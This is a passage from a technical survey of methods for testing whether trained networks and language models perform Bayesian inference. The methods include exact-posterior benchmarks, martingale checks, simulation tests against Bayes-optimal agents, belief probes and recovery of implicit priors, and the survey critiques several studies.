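This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero only when $q = P$, so $P$ is the unique best forecaster. Its forecast for the next observation is

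$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}),$$

the average of every hypothesis's forecast, weighted by that hypothesis's probability given the data so far. Statisticians call this the posterior predictive.

Ortega and colleagues point out that training never has to compute a posterior. Among all training sequences that begin with the same four tosses, coins of each bias already occur in proportion to their posterior probability given those tosses. A network that learns how often heads comes next in these sequences has therefore learned the posterior predictive.

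The proof describes the best forecaster, which training may not find. A trained network can match that forecaster only if it is large enough to represent $P$, has been trained on enough sequences, and has come close to the minimum of the loss. The test tasks must also come from the training distribution, because $P(\theta)$ serves as the prior.

### The coin example and the test procedure

With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, the exact forecast after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. After 3 heads in 4 tosses, it is 4/6. If a network says 0.70 instead, its expected extra loss on the next toss is

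$$\tfrac46\ln\frac{4/6}{0.70}+\tfrac26\ln\frac{2/6}{0.30}\approx 0.0026\ \text{nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of log loss for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. A network that only reported the frequency of heads so far, 0.75, would lose about 0.017 nats, nearly seven times as much. The size of the error can therefore help distinguish one learning rule from another.

To test a network this way, an inspector chooses a family of tasks for which she can calculate the posterior predictive and which is far too large for the network to memorize. She trains the network on random tasks from the family and compares its predictions with the exact ones at every position in new sequences, because an average over whole sequences could hide errors in the first few predictions, where the prior matters most. Then she tests the network on sequences longer than any in training. If it has learned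 a separate rule for each position, it should fail at positions beyond those in its training sequences.

The bandit player outputs choices instead of forecasts, so a Bayesian check has to compare its choices or internal states with those of an optimal player.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, call such test families Bayesian wind tunnels. In one, a secret code assigns each of 20 inputs a different one of 20 outputs. The network sees input–output pairs one at a time and must predict the output for each new input. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible codes, too many to memorize. After 12 pairs, 8 outputs remain, and the exact Bayesian prediction gives each a probability of 1/8.

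Their second family uses hidden Markov models, processes with a hidden state that jumps at random and emits a random symbol at each step. Each sequence begins with a description of a new five-state process, and the network must then track the probability of each state. The exact method, the forward algorithm, moves probability between states using the known jump probabilities, then reweights each state by how likely it was to emit the latest symbol. Because the description supplies these probabilities, the task tests how well a network tracks a changing state, not whether it can learn an unknown process.

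The researchers mainly compared entropies, which measure how spread out a forecast is. For example, the exact forecast over 8 remaining outputs has an entropy of 3 bits. Comparing entropies alone can miss serious errors, because forecasts of 2/3 and 1/3 for heads have the same entropy. The researchers therefore also compared the transformers' full forecasts with the exact ones. The average KL divergence was about 0.0008 nats for new inputs in the code task and 0.0001 nats for the hidden Markov task.

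A transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on the codes. Another transformer had an error of 0.000075 bits on hidden Markov sequences of 20 steps, the length used in training. Its error rose to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 at 50, with no sudden jump after step 20. Shuffling the labels of the hidden states made almost no difference.

When the researchers compared architectures, however, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times that of the more accurate transformer. They describe the more accurate one as optimized for the task, so its error shows what a transformer can achieve but is a poor guide to how well a typical one will perform.

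| Network | Code task, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov task, entropy error (bits) | Recall task, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

Mamba is a recurrent network whose memory update depends on the current input. An MLP is a plain feed-forward network, which here received the whole sequence at once. In the recall task, the networks saw 16 cue–target pairs and then had to give the target for a cue. This tests lookup more than Bayesian inference, because there is no uncertainty about the right answer.

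The LSTM, the type of network used in the bandit player, did well only on the codes, which only require keeping a list of the outputs used so far. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an LSTM can accumulate evidence about something fixed but can't track a changing state or look items up by content, that Mamba can reliably do the first two but not the lookup, and that a transformer can do all three. They call this a theorem, but they support it only with experiments. They acknowledge that better initialization or tuning might narrow the gaps.

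In a fourth task, a transformer saw six noisy examples of a linear function with three unknown weights and forecast the next value. Its forecasts were 0.034 nats from the exact Bayesian ones, compared with 0.22 nats for an MLP. The transformer's approximation is useful but far less exact than the results on the codes.

### What the wind-tunnel networks do inside

Agarwal and colleagues also examined how the networks carry out inference internally. In the code transformer's first layer, the keys for different inputs are almost at right angles, with an average overlap of 0.052, compared with 0.082 for random vectors. This would keep stored items from interfering with each other, as with fast weights. In deeper layers, the queries increasingly match only the keys of possibilities that the evidence hasn't ruled out. Late in training, the attention outputs spread along a smooth curve ordered by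 the entropy of the exact forecast, and the network's accuracy improved most where few possibilities remained. In Mamba, the last layer's activations form five clusters, one for each hidden state.

These patterns are consistent with the network setting up the hypotheses, eliminating some and then refining its confidence in the rest, but most of the evidence is correlational. Removing any single layer of the code transformer raised its error more than tenfold, though almost any large disturbance would do that. More specific evidence is that removing one attention head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other.

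Their most useful intervention for an inspector was to train a hidden Markov transformer without attention in its top two layers. At the training length, its error was only 0.0016 bits, low enough to pass most tests. The error rose to 0.56 bits at 30 steps and 1.79 bits at 50. A close match within the training length therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that fails soon beyond it.

The researchers limit their claim to the function that the networks compute, in tasks where the exact answer can be updated one observation at a time. Their transformers had at most about 2.7 million parameters, and they leave open whether large language models contain similar structures. They also argue that a network can't perform Bayesian inference in natural language if it fails in a wind tunnel. This claim is too strong, since a failure on one artificial task may only reflect how that network was trained.

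### Predicting errors outside the training tasks

A network that matches the Bayesian forecaster should also make the same mistakes. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) tested this with harder sequences, in which the network has to learn the transition probabilities as well as track the state. In one family, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair, and the two parts of the pair follow separate random processes. A forecaster that knows this has to learn only two 8-by-8 tables of transition probabilities, instead of one 64-by-64 table. Feder and Urbanke compared transformers with "informed Bayes", an exact forecaster that knows the family and the prior but not the tables behind a particular sequence.

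Two-layer transformers came close when the assignment of symbols to pairs was the same in every sequence. In a smaller version with 16 symbols, the assignment changed from sequence to sequence, so the network had to infer it each time. After 1,024 symbols, informed Bayes lost 0.038 bits per symbol relative to a forecaster given the exact process. The two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 bits, slightly more than the 0.124 lost by a Bayesian forecaster that ignores pairs. Eight-layer models with more training lost only 0.040. Comparing a network with several exact forecasters, each given different information, can therefore suggest which part of the structure the network has failed to learn.

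Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the labels of the 64 symbols in the tests without retraining the transformer, so both forecasters decoded every symbol as the wrong pair. Informed Bayes can't recover from this, however long the sequence, because it covers only processes in which the two parts are separate. For one type of process, they calculated that informed Bayes's loss would level off at 2.237 bits above that of a forecaster that knew the process. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's excess loss was 2.309 bits and informed Bayes's was 2.299.

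Another test replaced one or both of the underlying processes partway through a sequence. Under the theory, replacing both should add exactly twice as much loss as replacing one. The measured increase was 0.350 bits, against a prediction of 0.345. This is weaker evidence, since any forecaster that treats the two parts separately and in the same way would show the same doubling.

In another family, every symbol has its own transition probabilities, but all symbols share a preference for certain successors. When a symbol appeared for the first time, the transformers used what they had seen after other symbols, and their forecasts were within 0.015 bits of informed Bayes. Transformers trained on a family with no shared preference correctly spread their forecasts almost evenly in the same situation. In one setting, using the order of earlier symbols, rather than their frequencies alone, improved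 forecasts by nearly the same amount for a transformer (0.263 bits) as for informed Bayes (0.262 bits).

These results let an inspector estimate in advance how badly a network will do on certain unfamiliar tasks. They also show that a perfect Bayesian learner can stay wrong indefinitely when its prior excludes the truth. The evidence comes from artificial sequences and models of at most 26 million parameters. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching the exact Bayesian loss does not establish that the network computes a posterior.

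### How much error training can remove

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the error that better training could remove from the error that no forecaster could avoid. For squared error, the expected error is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{(\text{model}-\text{Bayes forecast})^2}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\text{variance of the truth given the data}}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

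After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the posterior variance of the coin's bias is about 0.0317. A model that predicts 0.70 instead of the exact Bayesian answer, 0.667, adds only $(0.70-0.667)^2\approx0.0011$ to the expected squared error. More training could remove at most the 0.0011, and only more tosses can reduce the rest. An inspector who measured only the total error could easily blame the network for error that comes mostly from a shortage of data.

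The researchers also bound the average Bayes gap for a simplified transformer. If it learns $m$ features from $N$ training prompts of $p$ examples each, then up to constants and logarithmic factors the gap is at most

$$m^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N,$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each example and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the Bayesian forecast changes with the examples. More features allow a closer approximation but need more data to fit. In experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer, a formula that combined $p$ and $N$ in this way explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with 3% or less for formulas that used only one of them.

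When training mixes several types of task, such as linear and nonlinear regression, uncertainty about which type a prompt contains falls exponentially with the number of examples, provided each new example favours the true type on average. If the inputs at test time differ from those in training, the gap between the meta-learner's predictions and the exact Bayesian answers can grow, but by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two input distributions.

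The title overstates what the bound proves. The simplified transformer gives every example equal weight, so it ignores their order. The proof also assumes that training finds the parameters with the lowest training loss. Real language models do respond to order, as Shen and colleagues measured in LLaMA. The split into Bayes gap and posterior variance holds for any model, but it doesn't show that a particular model's gap is small.

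### The martingale test

Nobody knows the prior that a language model learned from its training text, so we can't calculate its exact posterior. We can still check whether the model's predictions are consistent with each other. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) do this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* for exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin.

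After 3 heads in 4 tosses, the exact forecast is 4/6. Suppose the forecaster now imagines one more toss, drawn from its own forecast, and treats it as real. With probability 4/6 it imagines heads and its next forecast rises to 5/7, and with probability 2/6 it imagines tails and the forecast falls to 4/7. The average is

$$\tfrac46\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac26\cdot\tfrac47=\tfrac{28}{42}=\tfrac46.$$

The forecast doesn't change on average, because an imagined toss contains no new information. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.70 now, 0.80 after another head and 0.60 after a tail fails the test. Its average next forecast is $0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.6=0.74$, so imagined tosses alone make it more confident in heads on average.

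Passing the test doesn't show that the forecasts are good. A model that always forecasts 0.9 passes, as does one that reports the frequency of heads so far. The test also can't identify the prior. Failing the test rules out only the kind of Bayesian learning that the task calls for. For example, a forecaster who expects someone to swap the coin for a fair one after the next toss will forecast 4/6 for that toss and 1/2 for the one after. These forecasts are Bayesian, but they fail the test because the forecaster doesn't regard the tosses as interchangeable.

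Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 coin tosses and had them generate 25 or 100 more, many times. They checked whether the average toss drifted along the generated sequences and whether the tosses were related to each other as a Bayesian model implies. They compared the results with the range produced by a Bayesian model with a uniform prior. With 50 tosses as data, most reasonable priors would give nearly the same range.

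On the shorter sequences, most models stayed within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception. On the longer ones, Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a group fell outside it more often, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 but worse than the largest GPT-3. The researchers suggest that the later training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to follow instructions may be responsible. When the numbers were drawn from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, though GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian standard in other settings. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated in a task that described symptoms and diagnoses in words.

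Long generated sequences make this a harsh test, because a model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. Falck and colleagues raise this problem, so they rely mainly on short sequences and remove outliers. The failures on short sequences are therefore stronger evidence against the Bayesian account than the failures on long ones.

Uncertainty in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate as the models were given more tosses, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

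### Tests on later models

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a martingale test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They had it answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context, and read the probability of each option directly from its output. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. A model that kept repeating its early answers could also look stable.

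Prior-fitted networks, which are trained to imitate Bayesian inference using data sampled from a prior their designers choose, show a milder version of this. *Position* (2025) describes a martingale check in which their forecasts became slightly too narrow over the first few imagined observations and were stable after that.

Other recent tests state the prior in the task, which again allows comparison with exact answers. *BayesBench* (2026) compares language models' forecasts with the exact answer over 100 coin tosses, starting from a uniform prior. The models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1, making them overconfident.

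In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested language models on invented protein-classification problems in which the prior and the reliability of each experiment determine the exact posterior. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Modern reasoning models remained consistent over more than ten observations and computed the posterior exactly when it had a formula. When it had none, they could approximate it well by running code. These models may be applying Bayes' rule in written steps or in a program, which an inspector can read, so their success is weak evidence about the learning algorithm inside a single forward pass.

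## Checking whether a meta-learner's memory holds Bayesian beliefs

Comparing a network's forecasts with exact Bayesian answers doesn't show what the network stores from one step to the next, because two programs can make identical forecasts while keeping very different records of the past. An optimal agent needs only a belief state, a summary of past observations sufficient for optimal prediction or action. For a bandit with two independent levers, the counts of wins and losses on each lever are enough. If the network's memory held only these four counts, a computer could check the network's choice for every possible set of counts.

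### Simulation in both directions

Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test for this from theoretical computer science, where researchers compare two machines by asking whether each can simulate the other. Let $g$ and $f$ be the network's memory update and output function, and let $g^*$ and $f^*$ be those of the Bayes-optimal agent, which gets the best expected result for the given distribution of tasks. The Bayes-optimal agent simulates the network if a single map $\phi$ translates the network's memory states into its own so that

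$$\phi(g(x,s)) = g^*(x,\phi(s)), \qquad f(x,s)=f^*(x,\phi(s)).$$

The first equation requires that updating and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating. The second requires that both agents produce the same output. If each agent simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

A trained network can satisfy these equations only approximately, and nobody can test every history, so the inspector uses a sample of histories. She feeds each history to both agents and records their memory states after every step. In a bandit, both agents receive the same pulls and payouts, regardless of what either would have chosen. She trains a small network as $\phi$ and then measures two errors on held-out histories. The state error is the mean squared difference between the translated state and the Bayes-optimal agent's actual state. To measure the output error, she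 puts the translated state into the Bayes-optimal agent and compares its output with the network's. She then trains a second map, from Bayes-optimal states to network states, and repeats the measurements with the roles reversed.

Suppose one bandit player keeps the four tallies, while another keeps an ordered list of every pull and payout and computes the tallies from it before each choice. The two players make the same choice after every possible history. The list determines the tallies, so the tally player simulates the list player. The list player does not simulate the tally player, because the tallies don't determine the list. A win followed by a loss on the left lever gives the tallies $(1,1,0,0)$, and so does a loss followed by a win, so no map from tallies to lists can recover both orders. The tallies are a minimal belief state and the list is a redundant one, with about 1.1 trillion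 possible lists after 20 pulls but only 1,771 possible sets of tallies.

The state error from network to Bayes shows whether a network's memory lacks something it needs. A probe that decodes beliefs from the memory measures only this error, so the list player would pass, as would any network that retains its whole history in some form. Translating from Bayes back to the network shows whether the memory holds anything extra. This direction is not enough by itself either, because a memory that never changed would have no state error there. The map could send every set of tallies to its one state.

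A redundant memory isn't necessarily a fault, since the list player is optimal. But a trained network that remembers order might choose differently after a win followed by a loss than after a loss followed by a win. Checking each set of tallies once would then miss some of its behaviour.

### The 2020 comparison with optimal agents

Mikulik and colleagues chose 14 families of tasks in which they could calculate the optimal behaviour. In ten of them, the network forecast the next observation. Three of these used coins, three used outcomes with three possible values, two used exponentially distributed numbers and two used normally distributed numbers. The other four families were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose payouts and two with normally distributed payouts. Every lifetime lasted 20 steps. The networks had an LSTM layer between two ordinary layers, with a memory of 64 numbers for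 forecasting and 512 for bandits.

The researchers used Gittins indices as the benchmark for optimal bandit play. A lever's index is calculated from that lever's own record and includes the value of what another pull might reveal. The player pulls the lever with the higher index. This rule is optimal for a discounted game that never ends, so in a 20-pull game it is a very strong benchmark but may not be the best possible one.

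They trained ten networks on each family and tested them on 500 lifetimes. For forecasts, they summed the KL divergence from the exact answer over all 20 steps. For bandits, they compared rewards, because different policies can be equally good. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal agents on these measures, and they also worked in lifetimes of 30 steps.

The researchers also compared the ten networks with each other and with the optimal agent throughout training. The networks behaved differently early on, then approached the optimal agent's behaviour in very similar ways. This supports the theory that training converges to optimal behaviour if the network can represent it. Networks that saw only a short window of recent steps performed much worse. Widening the window to the whole lifetime almost removed the gap on some tasks, but performance levelled off on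 others.

For the structural comparison, the researchers first reduced each network's memory to between two and four numbers, the same number as in the optimal agent's belief state. These numbers captured 88–97% of the variation in the trained networks' memories, but they also captured 93–98% before training, so a high percentage doesn't show that the network has learned anything.

State errors were low in almost all cases. Output errors were also low when the researchers translated network states into Bayes-optimal ones, but not always in the other direction. They suspect the networks kept redundant information. For a coin, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same Bayes-optimal state but may lead to different network states. They note that training does not explicitly reward a minimal memory.

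Part of this output error may come from the method. To place a Bayes-optimal state in a network, the researchers had to fill in the whole memory, so they set the directions they had dropped to their average values. The network might never reach the resulting memory state in practice.

On the bandit tasks, the state error was often no lower after training than before. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights sends almost every history to a different memory state. A flexible map can then recover the tallies from those states, even though the network has learned nothing. Overall, the optimal agents' structure did not resemble that of untrained networks, but a probe alone could have suggested that it did.

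The study's conclusion that fully trained meta-learners and Bayes-optimal agents are computationally equivalent is therefore too strong, because its definition of equivalence requires each to simulate the other. The results support the claim that meta-learners behave near-optimally and that their memories contain the optimal beliefs along with additional information.

### Training the memory to predict

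*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a different training signal would remove the redundancy. It compared a standard RL² agent with one that also had to predict its next observation and reward. In both agents, a recurrent layer of 256 units feeds a bottleneck of 4 to 16 numbers, which a small network uses to choose actions. Reward trains all of the standard agent but only the action network of the predictive agent, whose memory is trained by prediction errors. A penalty also discourages the predictive agent's bottleneck from changing more than the predictions require.

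The researchers used six classes of task:

- **Two-armed bandit:** the payout rates stay fixed for 40 pulls.
- **Dynamic bandit:** each lever switches between two payout rates at random during 300 pulls.
- **Tiger:** one of two doors hides a treasure worth 10 and the other a tiger that costs 100. For a cost of 1, the agent can listen for the tiger, and what it hears is right 70% or 80% of the time.
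- **Dynamic Tiger:** the tiger also has a 10% chance of changing doors at each step.
- **Oracle bandit:** one of 11 levers reveals which of the others pays best.
- **Latent goal cart:** the agent steers a cart towards a hidden goal, using noisy information about its distance.

Minimal beliefs can depend on the order of observations. In Tiger, hearing the tiger once behind each door, in either order, leaves the odds even. In Dynamic Tiger with 80% accuracy, hearing it on the left and then, a step later, on the right gives a probability of about 0.42 that it is on the left, while the opposite order gives about 0.58. The belief is still a single number, but the later sound counts for more.

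The table gives state errors for the bottleneck, in hundredths. The dynamic bandit is the version with identical levers, and both Tiger tasks have 80% accuracy.

| Task | Network to Bayes, standard | Network to Bayes, predictive | Bayes to network, standard | Bayes to network, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
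| Tiger | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The predictive agent had the lower error in the Bayes-to-network direction in all six tasks. A probe would have missed much of this, because the standard agent's beliefs were as easy to decode as the predictive agent's, or slightly easier, on the dynamic bandit and both Tiger tasks. The network-to-Bayes figures for the dynamic bandits don't support Kuo and colleagues' description of the predictive bottleneck as best in both directions. Squared errors grow with the scale of the activations, so the Bayes-to-network comparison is fair only if the two agents' activations have a similar spread.

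The bottleneck's small size doesn't explain the improvement, because the standard agent also had a small bottleneck. Removing the penalty hurt the predictive agent most on the oracle bandit, where its network-to-Bayes error rose from 0.08 to 24.4. Training the memory on reward as well had no consistent benefit.

The improvement was also mostly limited to the bottleneck. On the two-armed bandit, the Bayes-to-network error for the recurrent layer was 21.37 in the predictive agent, compared with 11.43 in the standard one. The recurrent layer is the memory passed from one step to the next, and the action network receives it only through the bottleneck. The predictive agent therefore chooses actions using something close to a minimal belief, but its memory still holds redundant information. That information evidently has little effect on the bottleneck in the histories tested, though it could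 matter in others.

### The oracle bandit

On five of the six classes of task, both agents came close to the optimal reward, at least in the easier versions. On Dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy, only the predictive agent did. The standard agent failed most clearly on the oracle bandit. Of the ten ordinary levers, one pays 5 and the rest pay 1. The eleventh lever, the oracle, pays a tenth of the winning lever's number, so a payout of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the winner. Each lifetime lasts six pulls. Before discounting, using the oracle first and then the winning lever earns an average of $0.55 + 5 \times 5 = 25.55$. Trying the ordinary levers one by one and staying with the winning lever once it is found earns an average of 14.4.

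The standard agent learned to pull the oracle first but didn't use the answer consistently, while the predictive agent found the optimal policy. Kuo and colleagues attribute the standard agent's failure to poor representation learning, which is plausible because both agents had the same recurrent network. However, an agent that hasn't learned to act on the oracle's answer gains nothing by remembering it, so the standard agent's poor memory could also result from its poor policy. The test also used histories from the optimal agent, which the standard agent would rarely have produced itself, and this may have raised the standard agent's errors further.

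The training algorithm may also have contributed. Kuo and colleagues trained both policies with A2C, a fairly simple method. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) compared A2C with PPO, a stronger method. In its tasks, an agent controls about half the symbols fed into a small hidden machine and earns a reward if the machine ends in the right state. When the machine tracked a binary number's remainder after division by 3, A2C earned 51% of the best possible reward, barely above the 48% from random play, while PPO earned 96%. With five times as much training, A2C reached 95%, and a probe could then read the machine's state from the network. The extra training made no difference on another task, tracking whether the number of 1s was even.

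The observed symbols fully determine the state of these machines, so there is no uncertainty, and Allchin does not call this belief tracking. But the results show that a network can fail to learn a state it has the capacity to represent, since the same kind of recurrent network reported the state perfectly when Allchin trained it directly to do so. An inspector can use the same direct training to check whether a belief is missing because the network lacks capacity or because training failed.

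### What remains of the 2020 result

The oracle bandit result is consistent with the theory that Mikulik and colleagues tested, since they claimed optimality only when the network can represent the optimal policy and training finds it. But it shows that training can miss the optimum even on a six-step task. Near-optimal performance on simple bandits is therefore weak evidence about tasks where an agent must give up immediate reward to gain information it can use later.

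Recurrent memories were redundant in both studies, but this showed up in different measurements. In the 2020 study, state errors were mostly low and the mismatch appeared in the output errors, whereas Kuo and colleagues found large state errors in the recurrent layers. This is possibly because the 2020 study measured state error only after reducing the memory to a few numbers, which would hide redundant information held elsewhere. The studies also used different recurrent networks, training algorithms and sources of test histories.

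Kuo and colleagues argue that minimal beliefs help agents generalize. They trained a predictive agent and a standard agent on Dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy. When accuracy rose to 80%, the predictive agent averaged −15.9, close to optimal, while the standard agent averaged −25.6. An agent trained to predict may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a compact memory.

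### Checks without an optimal agent

Both studies needed tasks small enough for the researchers to calculate optimal behaviour. In many other tasks, an inspector knows how the environment works and can estimate the correct beliefs but can't calculate the best action. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured the mutual information between memory and belief, which is how many bits of information the memory contains about the belief. Where they couldn't calculate beliefs exactly, they used a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large set of guesses about the hidden state and updates the set after each observation.

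In one task, an agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and has to remember it until a junction 50 steps later. The belief covers 102 possible situations, or 6.67 bits. The best networks' memories carried about 6.5 bits of information on the belief, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. A memory that kept everything would also score well, so this measure can't detect redundancy by itself. The researchers therefore added random signals irrelevant to the task. Information about these signals fell during training and kept falling long after the agent had found the optimal policy. Training can evidently remove some unnecessary information even without an explicit reward for doing so, although this is weak evidence on whether it removes the order of pulls in a bandit.

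Untrained networks are an essential control for such measurements. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to predict rewards that followed an odour after a delay. In two versions of the task, a linear probe explained 61% and 67% of the variation in the correct beliefs, compared with 38% and 41% before training, so well over half of the score required no learning. Only the trained networks' memories changed over time as beliefs do. Smaller networks had less belief-like memories but predicted rewards about as well, so good predictions don't guarantee that a network tracks beliefs.

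For large language models, inspectors can use interventions as well as probes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Once a language model's forecasts had settled, linear probes at the best layer explained 83–99% of the variation in the exact Bayesian beliefs about the hidden state. A model that stored only its forecast for the next letter could also pass this test if beliefs and forecasts carried the same information, as they do in one of the four families of processes. In the other three, beliefs contain more information than forecasts by design, and the probes recovered the extra information.

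They then altered the part of the activations that the probe reads. Replacing the belief there with an unrelated one made forecasts much worse, while their other interventions left forecasts about as good as before. The models evidently use this information, though not fully. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts typically matched those of a predictor that looks back only three to five letters, and most models' activations contained enough information to make better forecasts than the models did. A transformer's memory can't be minimal, because a transformer keeps its entire input.

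If nobody can calculate the correct beliefs, an inspector can still run the simulation test on two networks, because neither agent has to be optimal, as Mikulik and colleagues point out. She could compare two training runs, or a large network with a smaller one she already understands. A close match in both directions would let her apply findings about one network to the other, but only for the kinds of history she tested. Covering enough of the possible histories is the main difficulty in complex environments. A match also wouldn't show that either network is Bayesian, because both might have learned the same mistake.

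## Recovering the prior a meta-learner has absorbed

A Bayesian learner starts each lifetime with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible tasks before seeing any data. The prior largely determines what the learner concludes from a handful of examples, so an inspector would want to know it. Comparing predictions may not reveal the prior, because learners with different priors can make the same predictions.

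Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown weights, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Two learners are given a single data point, $x = (1, 1)$ with $y = 1$, which implies that the weights add up to about 1. The first learner's prior is a bell curve around zero for each weight, so the most probable weights are an even split near $(0.5, 0.5)$. The second has a "spike-and-slab" prior, under which each weight is probably close to zero but may be large. Under this prior, the data point implies that one weight is near 1 and the other near 0. Either weight is equally likely to be the large one, so the average is also $(0.5, 0.5)$. For the input $(1, -1)$, the first learner's forecast has a single peak at 0, while the second's has two peaks, one on each side of 0. Both forecasts average 0, so an inspector who compares only average predictions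 can't tell the learners apart.

Comparing whole forecasts helps, but a single forecast may not be enough to identify the prior. A learner with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and a learner certain that the coin is fair both give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. After one head, the first learner gives 2/3 and the second still gives 1/2.

### Predictive Monte Carlo

Predictive Monte Carlo, a technique from Bayesian statistics, gets at the prior by having the model generate long sequences. Aswadi and colleagues tried it on a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior over the bias:

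1. Give the model an empty prompt. Draw a toss from its forecast, append the toss to the prompt, and continue for 450 tosses.
2. Compute the share of heads in the finished sequence. This is one draw from the model's prior.
3. Repeat the first two steps 1,000 times. A histogram of the shares shows the implicit prior.
4. Start again from a real prompt, such as 32 observed tosses, and compute the share over the observed and generated tosses together. This histogram shows the implicit posterior.

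Each generated toss shifts the forecast for the next one. A run of early heads makes further heads more likely, so every sequence settles on its own share of heads. With a uniform prior, these shares end up spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a prior that every coin is fair, the model would produce only sequences with about half heads.

For a prompt with 5 heads in 32 tosses, the exact posterior over the coin's bias is $\text{Beta}(1+5,\,1+27) = \text{Beta}(6, 28)$, with a mean of $6/34 \approx 0.18$ and a standard deviation of 0.064. Stopping after 450 generated tosses barely changes these values, since an exact forecaster's shares of heads would have a mean of 0.175 and a standard deviation of 0.062. The trained transformer's histograms closely matched both the uniform prior and $\text{Beta}(6, 28)$.

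For regression, the inspector supplies random inputs, the model generates the targets, and a least-squares fit to the finished sequence gives one draw of the weights. For chains in which each symbol depends on the previous one, she counts how often each transition between symbols occurs. She needs no access to the model's internals, but the model must output a full distribution. Earlier regression transformers output a single number, so Aswadi and colleagues trained new ones that assign probabilities to 256 ranges of values.

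### When the order of observations matters

Like the martingale test, the method assumes that the model treats its data as exchangeable, meaning that reordering a sequence doesn't change its probability. By de Finetti's theorem, the model then assigns sequences the same probabilities as if a coin were drawn from some prior and tossed repeatedly. The share of heads in an infinite sequence is that coin's bias. For chains of symbols, the probability of a sequence may depend only on its first symbol and the counts of each transition, and every symbol must keep recurring.

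A trained network meets these conditions only approximately. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the forecaster who expects someone to swap the coin for a fair one after the next toss gives heads a probability of 0.18 on that toss and 0.5 on every later one. The finished sequences would contain about 48% heads, so an inspector would report that the forecaster believes the coin is nearly fair, although the forecaster thinks the present coin is heavily biased. A network whose forecasts drift as it generates could lead her to the same mistake, and her answer would depend on how long a sequence she had it generate.

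Weaker conditions are enough, roughly that the drift dies out, but Aswadi and colleagues verified none of them and say that no practical test exists. They argue that a match between a recovered distribution and a known reference supports the result. This is reasonable, but it applies only when the inspector already has the answer. They also gave a network trained on eight regression tasks a prompt from an unfamiliar task. The recovered posterior matched neither of the two they had calculated, and they could not tell whether the network or the method caused the mismatch.

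Nobody knows yet whether the method works on large language models, several of which failed Falck and colleagues' martingale test. Aswadi and colleagues propose starting with a small transformer trained on a mixture of behavioural personas, and using the method to track how adversarial examples change the probability the model assigns to each persona. This proposed experiment would come closer to showing what goals a system has learned to pursue.

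### The task-diversity threshold

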